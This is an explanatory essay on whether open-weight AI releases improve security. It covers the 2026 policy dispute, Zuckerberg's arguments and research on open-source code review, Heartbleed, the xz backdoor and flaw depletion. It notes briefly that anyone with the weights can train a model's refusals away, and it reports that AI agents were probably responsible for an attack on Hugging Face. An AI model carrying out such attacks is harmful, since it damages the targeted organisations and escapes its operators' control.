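# Does open access to powerful AI models improve security? The software record, and why biological misuse differs

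## The argument for open access and its five premises

Open access to an AI model means that its developer publishes the model itself, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and change it. Meta and several Chinese companies have released models this way. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. Whether governments should restrict open models is an old question that became urgent in the summer of 2026, and much of the disagreement is about security. Critics point out that criminals can also get a published model, and that nobody can take it back. Supporters cite the history of open source software, whose human-readable code anyone may read, change and redistribute. They argue that when everyone can inspect and use a powerful tool, people find and fix its flaws, and computer systems become harder to attack. Some supporters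 extend this reasoning to biological weapons, but others, including the argument's most prominent proponent, hesitate to do so.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a hotel's electronic locks should reject a guest's key card after checkout, but a programming mistake makes them accept it for one more day. The mistake is a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid. A former guest who works out how to get back into the room has an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. The lock maker's corrected software is a patch. It protects only the doors on which the hotel has installed it, so a hotel that delays the update stays exposed.

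Until the lock maker learns of the mistake, no patch can exist, and the vulnerability is called a zero-day. A guest who finds the mistake can post it online, or she can tell the maker first and the public later, so that a patch is ready when the public finds out. Security researchers call the second option coordinated disclosure.

### Code, weights and two meanings of "secure"

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training the model on data. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, usually without the training data. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, reserves the term "open-source" for AI models that also come with their training data and code, which would let an outsider build a similar model. Public debate mostly ignores this difference.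 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calls the company's Llama models open source, though they are open-weight models. The distinction matters for the argument because nobody can read billions of weights line by line, as a programmer can read source code.

The alternative to an open-weight model is a hosted model, which people can use only through the developer's own service. The developer can monitor and limit their use, and refuse or revoke access. Someone who holds a model's weights has full access to it, and no provider has these controls over their use.

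"Security" also covers two claims here. One is that openness makes the model itself more secure, because outsiders find ways it misbehaves or can be tricked, and someone then fixes them. The other is that an open model makes other software more secure, because a bank or a hospital can use it to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, since a model whose safeguards anyone can remove in an afternoon might still be excellent at finding bugs in a web browser.

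### Zuckerberg's statement of 2024

Zuckerberg made nearly the whole case for open access in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg*, timed to the release of Meta's Llama 3 models. He was responding to Patel's point that developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Patel asked what would then stop someone from using a much better future model as a tutor for growing smallpox.

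Zuckerberg granted the point about the refusals, but said that a world in which one institution has far more powerful AI than everyone else might be as dangerous as one in which AI is everywhere. Someone who could travel back a year or two, knowing the security holes found since, could break into almost any system, he said, and a very intelligent AI might be in much the same position. He said society had so far dealt with security holes largely through open source software, which lets banks, hospitals and governments all adopt an improvement instead of leaving it in one company's products. Software becomes more secure, he argued, because more people can see it and "more people can bang on it", and "the world can get upgraded together pretty quickly."

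Patel asked how this would work in practice against someone who wants to cause mayhem. Zuckerberg replied that an attacker with a weaker AI will succeed less often against a system that a stronger AI protects. That is probably true, but it is a different argument from the one about hardening. It applies only if the defender has the better model, and an open release gives both sides the same model.

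Patel then asked what would follow if bioweapons were not like that. "I don't know that everything in the world is like that," Zuckerberg said. He thought it made sense that the people most worried about AI concentrate on bioweapons, and suggested that developers could leave certain knowledge out of a model's training. He also accepted that a sufficiently bad actor, with no other AI to balance him, could be a risk. He had not promised to publish everything, and said Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed qualitatively and Meta judged release irresponsible. Asked what such a change would look like, he said the model's behavior mattered less than which harms Meta could not mitigate afterwards.

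When Zuckerberg repeated his case in an open letter the same year, TIME quoted an objection from Miotti, the director of the campaign group Control AI. Miotti said that with catastrophic dangers "offense needs only to get lucky once" while defense has to succeed every time. His objection concerns the offense-defense balance, which is how much a given advance helps attackers compared with defenders. Zuckerberg's case depends on the balance favoring defenders in software, either already or once enough people have the tools.

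### The five premises

Neither Zuckerberg nor anyone else among the supporters numbers the steps, but the argument from open source software comes apart into five.

1. *Inspection.* Wide access brings defenders who look. Publishing code only permits scrutiny. The premise is that people with the skill and the time then do the work and report what they find.
2. *Depletion.* Fixing flaws shrinks the stock of them. If a program contains a limited number of serious vulnerabilities, every repair leaves attackers with less to use. If the stock is enormous, or if new code adds flaws as fast as programmers remove old ones, a thousand repairs may change very little.
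3. *Repair.* Fixes arrive before attackers do. Someone has to write the patch, distribute it and install it, and an attacker who is quicker than the slowest of these steps still gets in.
4. *Transfer.* What holds for code holds for weights. The record of open source software counts as evidence about AI models only if people can inspect, correct and update a model in something like the way they do a program.
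5. *Delay.* Restriction costs defenders more than attackers. Holding a model back, on this view, keeps it from the hospital's two-person IT department while a well-funded attacker finds something equivalent elsewhere.

Inspection, depletion and repair are claims about ordinary software, and researchers can test them against decades of data. Transfer has a much shorter record, and it has to hold for both meanings of "secure". The case for open models as bug-finding tools depends little on the analogy with code, because what matters is who uses the tool and how quickly the bugs are fixed. The claim that openness makes the model itself safer depends almost entirely on that analogy.

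Delay differs from the other premises because it compares two policies. Even if openness made software no safer in absolute terms, a supporter could still be right to prefer it if restriction would have left defenders worse off. The result of the comparison depends largely on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. It also depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a hosted model's release and the release of an open-weight model of similar ability. A long lag gives defenders time if they are the ones who have the hosted model. Some developers therefore arrange a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does. Which defenders they select then matters a great deal.

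A premise can also hold in one field and fail in another. Supporters of open access may be right about web servers but wrong about biological viruses, where the worry is that repair is far too slow.

### Who defends openness in 2026

The software argument returned in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, responded within weeks. Its *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes software security as a race through four stages: detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating the response and releasing the patch. An open project spreads these stages over a community, whereas in a closed project one vendor has to do all four, and nobody else can step in if that vendor is slow or mistaken. The company also argues that secrecy protects less than it did, because AI tools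 increasingly help people work out what a closed program does without its source code. It expects that others can build systems comparable to Mythos, perhaps with smaller models and good security expertise, so that open models give defenders the same class of abilities "attackers can reach for".

That last step is an argument from low marginal risk. It works if attackers would have had the ability anyway, but it does not show what happens when an open release gives them that ability.

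In July the dispute moved to Washington. The immediate cause, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading American ones. On July 24 a group of companies led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, issued an open letter against restrictions. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, among them Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. By August 3 Microsoft's copy listed more than 270, and Google, Amazon and OpenAI had joined.

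The letter is mostly about cost, competition and customers' control over their own technology, and it does not mention biology. On security, the signatories first concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them on release and modified versions are hard to trace. They then make both security claims, that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable ability, and that a broad community of researchers can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. They connect software to AI in a single sentence, which begins "Just as open-source software demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They therefore treat the record of software as settled and assume the transfer premise without arguing for it. They also want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", which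 is a reasonable rule for a product that a company can recall, but published weights cannot be recalled after someone has demonstrated a harm with them.

OpenAI's signature is a little surprising because, two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The article also observed that developers of closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. That is fair, but many signatories have commercial interests in open models too, and neither side's interests settle who is right. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and many of the other signatories build on free models or rent out the computers for them.

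Think tanks have mostly defended openness on grounds other than security. Cato puts security second, arguing that the greater danger at present is to innovation and liberty if the government favors one kind of model. It also gets its one security example wrong. It says Anthropic's Claude attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI has said that its own agents were probably responsible for that attack, which took place in July. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes the more modest claim that open-weight systems are "not inherently less secure" than closed ones, which could be true even if a particular open model is a bad idea.

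On August 10, Meta launched Muse Glimmer, a family of open models designed to run on a laptop (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). It also promised to publish the weights of a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). In an accompanying essay, *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta, 2026), Zuckerberg makes almost the same argument as in 2024, that widely used open source systems have proved more secure because more people can find flaws in them, harden them and upgrade easily. He now also addresses the problem of both sides holding the same model, writing that defenders will have more computing power to run it and, in some cases, better models.

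This argument is stronger than the one he gave Patel, though it fits a government agency or a large bank much better than a small clinic. Zuckerberg expects open models to make systems more secure "over time", and he is certain only about a later stage, when AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure. For the near term, he proposes that developers give the US government unfinished versions of new models so that its engineers can patch critical systems early. The industry's best-known advocate of openness is, in effect, proposing a defender-first window.

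On biology, Zuckerberg calls for "additional humility" because history offers few precedents. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is no money in it, and he says Meta should change course if harmful cases begin to appear. He wants governments to control physical materials, which he thinks is easier than controlling knowledge, and to speed up the approval of new treatments. One existing physical control is synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check what customers order and who they are. Zuckerberg also praises the open biological models of Biohub, the research organization that he and his wife support. AI for biology includes biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data that propose proteins or genetic sequences. Whether to release these tools openly is a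 separate question from whether to release chatbots openly.

### Who objects, and to what

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only leading AI developer that declined to sign the July letter. Many people took this to mean that the company wanted a ban. In a statement on Anthropic's website on July 27, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated one and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

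Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. But he does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers; he thinks the opposite is "at least as likely". His example is biology, where defense takes years even when it goes well. He presents this as a worry and does not claim to have shown it. He proposes mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. For biology, these tests would have to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it.

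The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has less of a commercial stake. Its 2025 paper *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* called open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and in the same passage warned that harmful abilities can spread through them rapidly and irreversibly. A developer that stops offering a download can slow the spread but cannot undo it. AISI's July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, says that openly releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because the developer permanently loses the means to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. On cyber tasks, AISI found that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier.

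Everyone in this dispute, including the signatories of the July letter, accepts that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. What this implies depends on how dangerous the model is, and several proposals start from that point. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of release, in which a rigorous risk assessment determines how freely a developer may publish. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting American developers from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation.

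The US government has so far stayed closer to the signatories' position. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported on August 5, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, that the White House's plan for voluntary vetting of advanced models leaves out lower-cost open models. A later Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, says officials were discussing a rule that would require companies to disclose publicly when they use Chinese models, but had not restricted the models themselves.

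## Inspection: do many people examine open code?

### Linus's law and Levy's objection

The inspection premise goes back to Eric Raymond, an American programmer who studied how Linus Torvalds built Linux with volunteers across the internet. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his essay on open source, Raymond proposed what he called Linus's law: "Given a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base ..." His shorter version became far better known: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

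The short version leaves out an important condition, that people are already working on the program. Raymond was describing beta-testers, who run unfinished versions and report what breaks, and co-developers, who change the code themselves. To keep them involved, Torvalds released improvements constantly, sometimes daily. He wanted as many hours of debugging as he could get, even if the code became less stable. The law does not cover a program that anyone could read but nobody does. In a section added later to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (2002) wrote that bug reports from most ordinary users tend not to be very useful because those users do not know the source code.

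*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) quotes the classic objection from Elias Levy, who moderated a leading mailing list on security flaws: "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?" In the extract from his article in Linux Today's *Wide Open Source*, Levy points out that attackers found many of the holes in open programs first, and that defenders sometimes learned of a hole only when they found an intruder's tools on a compromised machine.

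A programmer who helped write Mailman, an open source program for running mailing lists, admitted in Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security* that his code had contained glaring holes for three years, until March 2000. He had written it before he knew much about security. He wrote that anyone with a basic search command and a little security knowledge could have found the holes in seconds. He also worried that believing many others inspect open code made people too trusting. Garfinkel (1999), in *Open Source*, thought open code should be more secure than closed code, but he also described devastating flaws that were found only years after the code was in wide use.

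Openness could also improve security even if few people read the code. *Open Source Security* quotes Vincent Rijmen, a designer of the encryption standard AES, who thought the larger benefit was that publication forces programmers to write clearer code and keep to standards. That is plausible, since people tend to take more care with work that others may see. But it is hard to test, and most of the research has involved comparing programs or counting the people who work on them.

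### Open and closed programs compared

Schryen compared 17 widely used packages, eight open and nine closed, choosing programs that do similar jobs, such as the Firefox and Internet Explorer browsers or the Apache and Microsoft web servers. He took their published vulnerabilities from the US government's National Vulnerability Database as it stood in January 2009, then searched vendors' and independent websites by hand to see which flaws had a patch four weeks later.

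| Median across packages | Open (8) | Closed (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of published flaws, from 0 to 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of flaws rated highly severe | 30.3% | 46.0% |
| Share of flaws still without a patch | 17.6% | 30.4% |

Open software looks better in every row, but Schryen concluded that the two groups do not differ significantly. If openness made no difference to severity, gaps as large as those in the first two rows would still occur by chance about 11% and 6% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff. With only 17 packages, a modest real advantage could easily miss that cutoff, so his results are weak evidence against a small effect of openness, though they are good evidence against a large one.

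Schryen found that patching varied widely among closed packages. Microsoft had left 4 percent of the flaws in Office 2003 unpatched and 66 percent of those in Internet Explorer 7. Apache, the worst open package, had 26 percent unpatched. He concluded that a vendor's policy matters more than whether its code is public, although open development seems to prevent "extremely bad" patching. He also found no visible difference between open and closed packages in how published flaws accumulated over time.

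Ross Anderson, a security researcher cited by Schryen, showed that in theory open and closed systems are equally secure under ideal conditions. Publishing the code makes flaws easier for both defenders and attackers to find, and if it helps both equally, the effects cancel. Openness then improves security only where conditions are not ideal, for instance where defenders examine the code more than attackers do.

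The two browsers in Schryen's sample also show that counting flaws is a risky way to judge security. Internet Explorer 7 and Firefox 2 came out within a week of each other in October 2006. By January 2009 the database listed fewer than half as many vulnerabilities for Explorer (74) as for Firefox (167), but more of Explorer's had no patch (49, against 34 for Firefox).

A flaw enters the database only if someone finds it and publishes it. A program can therefore have few listed flaws because its developers were careful, because nobody searched, or because the company quietly fixed its own mistakes. Schryen warned that his data left out undisclosed flaws, and that a program's popularity with people who hunt for flaws probably affects how many they publish. Nearly all the research on this premise has the same problem.

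### More people on the same file

In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, files that many developers had changed were more likely to have vulnerabilities, although they should be safer if many eyeballs protect code. In *Secure open source collaboration* (2009), Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams compared records of who had changed each file with the vulnerabilities found after release. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability than files with fewer developers. A year later they added the programming language PHP and Wireshark, a tool for analyzing network traffic. In all three projects, files with six or more developers were at least four times more likely to have a vulnerability.

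Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, covered 10,454 files and 557 developers in the kernel over 16 months. Of the files that nine or more people had changed, 44.4 percent turned out to have a vulnerability, compared with 2.9 percent of the rest. However, files changed by that many people were rare and accounted for less than a tenth of all the vulnerable ones.

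This does not show that extra developers cause flaws, because vulnerable kernel files had also gone through far more changes, about 14 on average against 4 for the others, and each change is a chance to make a mistake. Frequently changed files may also be the important ones, which attackers and researchers search hardest, so Meneely called files without a known vulnerability "neutral" rather than safe. One of his results even supports Raymond's view. Files were more likely to be vulnerable when separate groups of developers had worked on them without much contact, as one would expect if pooling different perspectives helps.

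A more basic limitation is that these studies counted people who changed a file, but Linus's law is usually taken to be about people who look at it. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) came closer to counting readers. It studied Chromium, the open source project behind Google's Chrome browser, where developers review each other's changes. It used 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release to identify the files that reviewers had failed to protect.

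Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after accounting for file size. Perhaps developers call in extra reviewers when a change already looks risky. But files were less likely to be vulnerable when their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed security flaws. Reviewers' experience with such flaws seems to have mattered more than the number of reviewers.

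An experienced programmer won't necessarily notice a security flaw. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews that caught a vulnerability with reviews that missed one in Chromium OS, Google's open source operating system. Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when a change touched many files. Surprisingly, developers with more reviewing experience were also more likely to miss one, though this may be because they get the hardest changes.

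Part of the explanation is that vulnerabilities are harder to notice than ordinary bugs. If a browser's print button does nothing, thousands of users will notice, and some will complain. A vulnerability usually leaves the program working normally for people who use it as intended, and finding it means asking what else the program could be made to do. In 2015 Meneely and two colleagues compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium and found only a weak association between them. The files with the most bugs for their size were not the files with the most vulnerabilities. A community can therefore be very good at making a program reliable, as Raymond observed, without being nearly as good at making it secure.

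### Who reports the flaws

For *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (2021), Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues collected the names credited with reporting flaws in four large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, Apache, PHP and the Mozilla programs, which include Firefox. They could name a reporter for 4,756 vulnerabilities and counted 2,193 reporters in all, most of them individuals.

About 80 percent of the reports came from 20 percent of the reporters, but in the kernel and Mozilla, roughly half of each year's reporters had never reported a flaw before. Alexopoulos and colleagues concluded that large projects depend on both frequent reporters and newcomers, and that the absence of either is cause for concern.

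Most of the prolific reporters were specialists. Only 83 of the 2,193 reporters had reported flaws in more than one of the four projects, and many of the busiest concentrated on one kind of flaw. About half of the reports came from people who named an employer or other organization. Mozilla's people accounted for a third of the reports on its programs. Google, the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 and the Linux company Red Hat were prominent among reporters of kernel flaws.

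Mozilla paid bounties to the people who reported at least 27 percent of its vulnerabilities. Bounties were paid for at most 2 percent of Linux kernel vulnerabilities, but people kept reporting them. Many kernel reporters were probably employed by companies that depend on Linux, but a comparatively large number named no affiliation and may have been volunteers.

The premise that many people inspect open code holds up fairly well for these four projects, since hundreds of outsiders examined the code and reported problems. But the four are among the largest and longest-lived open source projects in the world, and the researchers caution that smaller ones may differ. They also found that most reporters had never contributed code to any of the four projects. A large user base or a busy team of programmers therefore does not show that anyone is checking a project's security; OpenSSL, for example,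 had an enormous user base, but almost nobody was checking it.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library of code that programmers build into other software, and a large share of the world's web servers use it to encrypt traffic. In 2011 a German graduate student, Robin Seggelmann, sent the project a feature called the heartbeat, which lets two computers check that their connection is still alive. One sends a short message and the other sends it back. His code did not check that the message was as long as the sender claimed, so an attacker could trick a server into returning whatever lay next to the message in its memory, including passwords and encryption keys. One of OpenSSL's few core developers reviewed the code, missed the mistake and accepted it, and the project released the feature in March 2012.

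The code was then open to everyone for two years. In the spring of 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and a team at the Finnish security company Codenomicon, all security professionals doing their jobs, independently found the flaw. Mehta was auditing the source code, which he could do because it was public. The Finnish team was improving a product that tests software from the outside, an approach that also works on closed programs. OpenSSL announced the flaw, which Codenomicon named Heartbleed, and released a patch on April 7. The internet research firm Netcraft estimated that about half a million secure websites were vulnerable by then.

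After Heartbleed, Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation behind OpenSSL, said that it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations and that one person worked on the code full time. Alexopoulos and colleagues quote Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, as saying of Heartbleed, "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking."

Within weeks, the Linux Foundation set up a fund for neglected but essential projects. A dozen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, and the fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. James Walden, a computer scientist, studied the results in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), using OpenSSL's records and an interview with one of its developers. By the end of 2016, the number of changes per month had tripled, the code had become much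 less complex, and the project had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

OpenSSL had fewer known vulnerabilities before Heartbleed than after it, but Walden concluded that it was more secure afterward, and that a short list of known vulnerabilities may only mean that a project puts little effort into finding them. His study covers one project, and it cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the publicity, which arrived at the same time. But OpenSSL's code was equally public before and after Heartbleed, so openness alone cannot explain the improvement.

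### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed was an accident. Ten years later, someone exploited the usual practices of open-source development to deliberately plant a flaw in xz Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained the tools largely alone and without pay.

In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful improvements. During 2022 other accounts, which investigators suspect were part of the same operation, complained on the project's mailing list that work was too slow and pressed Collin to share control. He replied that xz was an unpaid hobby, that he had been struggling with his mental health, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions.

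The versions he released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way in that would have let whoever controlled it run commands on many of the Linux machines that installed them. He had disguised parts of it as files for testing the software. Another part was in the packaged download but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally read the code. A reviewer could have read every line of source in that repository and still missed how the parts fitted together.

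Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, had no role in developing xz. He was measuring the performance of a test machine when he noticed that remote logins used too much processing power and took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz, found that someone had tampered with it and published a warning on March 29, 2024. Test versions of Debian, Fedora and some other Linux systems already included the backdoor, but it had not reached the stable versions that most servers run.

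Supporters of open source reasonably count this as a success. An outsider could trace a small oddity into someone else's software without asking permission, and within hours programmers around the world were analyzing the backdoor. Closed software is also vulnerable to this kind of attack. In 2020 intruders hid a backdoor in updates from the software company SolarWinds, and it went unnoticed for months until a security company that used the product discovered that its own systems had been hacked.

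Still, nobody found the xz backdoor by reviewing xz. An unusually skilled and curious engineer found it through a side effect that a more careful attacker might have avoided. Jia Tan also got in because too few people were examining the project, and its exhausted maintainer welcomed help. He got in through open participation rather than open code. The database program SQLite, for instance, publishes its code but generally takes no contributions from outsiders.

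### OSS-Fuzz

Much of the inspection of open code no longer requires anyone to read it. In fuzzing, a machine tests a program by feeding it enormous numbers of malformed inputs and recording which ones make it crash, since a crash often points to a vulnerability. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016, in large part because of Heartbleed, to fuzz important open source projects continuously and free of charge. Google's computers build each program from its source code with extra checks added, run the tests and send any failure privately to the maintainers, who normally have 90 days before Google makes the report public.

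Google reports that by May 2025 the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in about 1,000 projects. These self-reported figures give little indication of how many of the flaws an attacker could have used. Still, the vulnerability count is well over twice the number that Alexopoulos and colleagues collected from two decades of reports on four of the largest projects.

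OSS-Fuzz is probably the best evidence for the inspection premise, because it depends on public code to work at this scale. Google doesn't need contracts with a thousand separate vendors, and it can build the extra checks into each program, which outsiders can rarely do with closed software. Companies that make closed software can fuzz their own products, and the large ones do. Attackers can fuzz open code too, so the advantage for defenders comes from Google paying for the computers and reporting bugs to the maintainers first.

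OSS-Fuzz also needs someone who understands a program to write the small pieces of code that feed it test inputs, and someone to deal with the reports. Fuzzing is good at finding memory errors like Heartbleed but much worse at finding mistakes in permissions or encryption, where Alexopoulos and colleagues found a separate group of specialists at work. It also can't be relied on to catch a hostile maintainer. OSS-Fuzz was already testing xz when, in 2023, Jia Tan persuaded its operators to switch off a feature in those tests that might have exposed the backdoor he later added.

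AI models now also do some of this searching, which may make skilled review less expensive. Until now, inspecting open code has taken skill, pay and tools as well as access. The assumption that many people examine open code therefore holds for projects like Firefox and the Linux kernel, which have all of these, but it is much less safe for the thousands of small packages that resemble xz.

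## Depletion: does fixing flaws make software safer over time?

Fixing flaws makes a program harder to attack only if it leaves noticeably fewer for attackers to find. Researchers can't count undiscovered flaws, so they have relied on indirect signs, mainly whether reports of old flaws become rarer and how often two people find the same flaw.

### Why openness may cancel out

Ross Anderson's argument that openness makes no difference under ideal conditions begins with ordinary testing. He first set out the argument in 2002 in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* and developed it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

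Testers find the most obvious flaws first. In the first ten minutes they might find a flaw that shows up about once every ten minutes, and half an hour later one that shows up every 42 minutes. After t hours they have removed most of the flaws that show up more often than once every t hours, leaving mostly rarer ones. A large program has flaws of every degree of rarity. In Anderson's model, about as many flaws show up once every 100 to 1,000 hours as once every 10 to 100 hours.

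A flaw that causes failures at a rate ε survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−εt). If the number of flaws at each rate is proportional to 1/ε, the surviving flaws together cause failures at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on how good the code was at the start. If K is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing will run for about 10,000 more before someone finds the next flaw. This fits an observation from IBM's mainframes in the 1980s that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it can run for 100,000 hours between failures.

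Now suppose the code is closed, and that this makes flaws five times harder to find. (Anderson cites an estimate of three to five times for mature systems.) The defenders' 10,000 hours find only as many flaws as 2,000 would have with the source code, so more flaws remain. An attacker with the source code would find one in about 2,000 hours. Without it, he works five times more slowly and needs about 10,000 hours, the same as before. The factor by which secrecy slows everyone down, λ, cancels because it applies equally to the defenders' effort and the attacker's.

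In the formula, a company can help break the tie by letting its own staff test with the source code while outsiders work without it. Anderson expected this benefit to fade quickly, because a few dozen employees soon contribute very little compared with tens of thousands of outside users trying the product.

The depletion premise holds under the same formula, since failure rates fall as people test and repair software. But each halving of the failure rate requires as much testing as the program has already had. A program that has had five years of steady testing needs five more to halve the rate, and another ten to halve it again.

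### What breaks the tie

Anderson assumed that a program has enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. None of these assumptions holds fully for real software, and most of his second paper is about how they fail.

Some of the departures favor open code. Any extra care that programmers take with public code lowers K. Linux users may report a problem where Windows users would just restart the computer. Volunteers may also feel less pressure than companies to add features, which bring new flaws. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about a flaw. Anderson's research group had often seen vendors do so until something like a television report forced them to ship a patch.

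Other departures favor closed code. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, anyone can search the Linux source for places where it might work, but trying the attack on Windows takes much more effort. Attackers can also see in source code which parts are new, and experienced testers know that most flaws are in new code. Volunteers tend to fix what annoys them, so a hostile government may study a dull component, such as smartcard reader software, more closely than any volunteer does. Paid maintainers may also be easier to organize than volunteers once the excitement of a new project wears off.

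Related flaws can help either defenders or attackers. Compiler tools and better training helped defenders against a whole family of memory errors at once. Attackers benefited in the case of the processors that banks use to protect cash machine PINs. Hardly anyone outside the payment industry had studied these processors for about 20 years, but after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed and the technology became largely ineffective.

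Anderson did not claim to know the net effect of all this. He noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If testing by users were all that mattered, Windows should have been that much more reliable. He guessed that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing. Schryen's small comparison of open and closed packages is consistent with no difference between them.

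Anderson also pointed out that attackers have an advantage when flaws are numerous and each is hard to find, whether or not the system is open. Imagine a system with a million flaws, each so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours on average to hit it. An attacker needs only one flaw and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours, a thousand times as long, will remove about a thousand flaws but has only a one in a thousand chance of removing the one the attacker found.

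### Rescorla's doubt

In 2004 the security specialist Eric Rescorla asked, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, whether the effort spent finding flaws was achieving anything. He reasoned that if it was, reports of flaws in any particular version of a program should become less frequent as the version ages, because its flaws are running out.

He used a US government index of vulnerabilities, the forerunner of the database Schryen later used, and dated each flaw by the release of the earliest affected version. He then looked separately at four operating systems, two closed (Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1) and two open (FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). None showed a reliable decline in the rate of reports. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Serious flaws did not run out any faster than trivial ones.

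Pooling all 1,391 usable flaws did produce a downward curve. The paper gives its half-life as about two and a half years in one place and three and a half in another. Rescorla considered this a best case because pooling exaggerates depletion. A program released in 2000 cannot have any five-year-old flaws by 2003, so old flaws look scarcer than they are.

He drew a conclusion that many security researchers disliked. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she reports it, the vendor announces a patch, and attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement and break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch. If she says nothing, no harm follows unless an attacker finds the flaw too. In that case, the attacker exploits it secretly until someone notices, and then the same wave of attacks on unpatched machines follows.

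Call the damage from the public wave C_pub, the damage from the secret attacks C_priv, and the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw p. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks would add a tenth to the total damage, p has to be above 91 percent. But if flaws are so plentiful that they hardly run out, p is close to zero. Publishing a flaw then mostly creates attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

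Much of this depends on slow patching, which makes C_pub large, and Rescorla accepted that automatic updates would make disclosure look better. He also limited the argument to routine flaws of familiar kinds, and called his data "in quite bad shape". His results do not rule out depletion, because his data included only a few dozen flaws for some programs, and his tests could easily have missed a slow decline.

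### OpenBSD's old flaws

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tried again with better records because of that index's limitations. For *Milk or Wine*, they chose OpenBSD, an open source operating system whose developers had long made security their priority and whose records include every change to the code. They deliberately picked a case favorable to finding depletion. If OpenBSD showed none, less careful projects presumably would not either.

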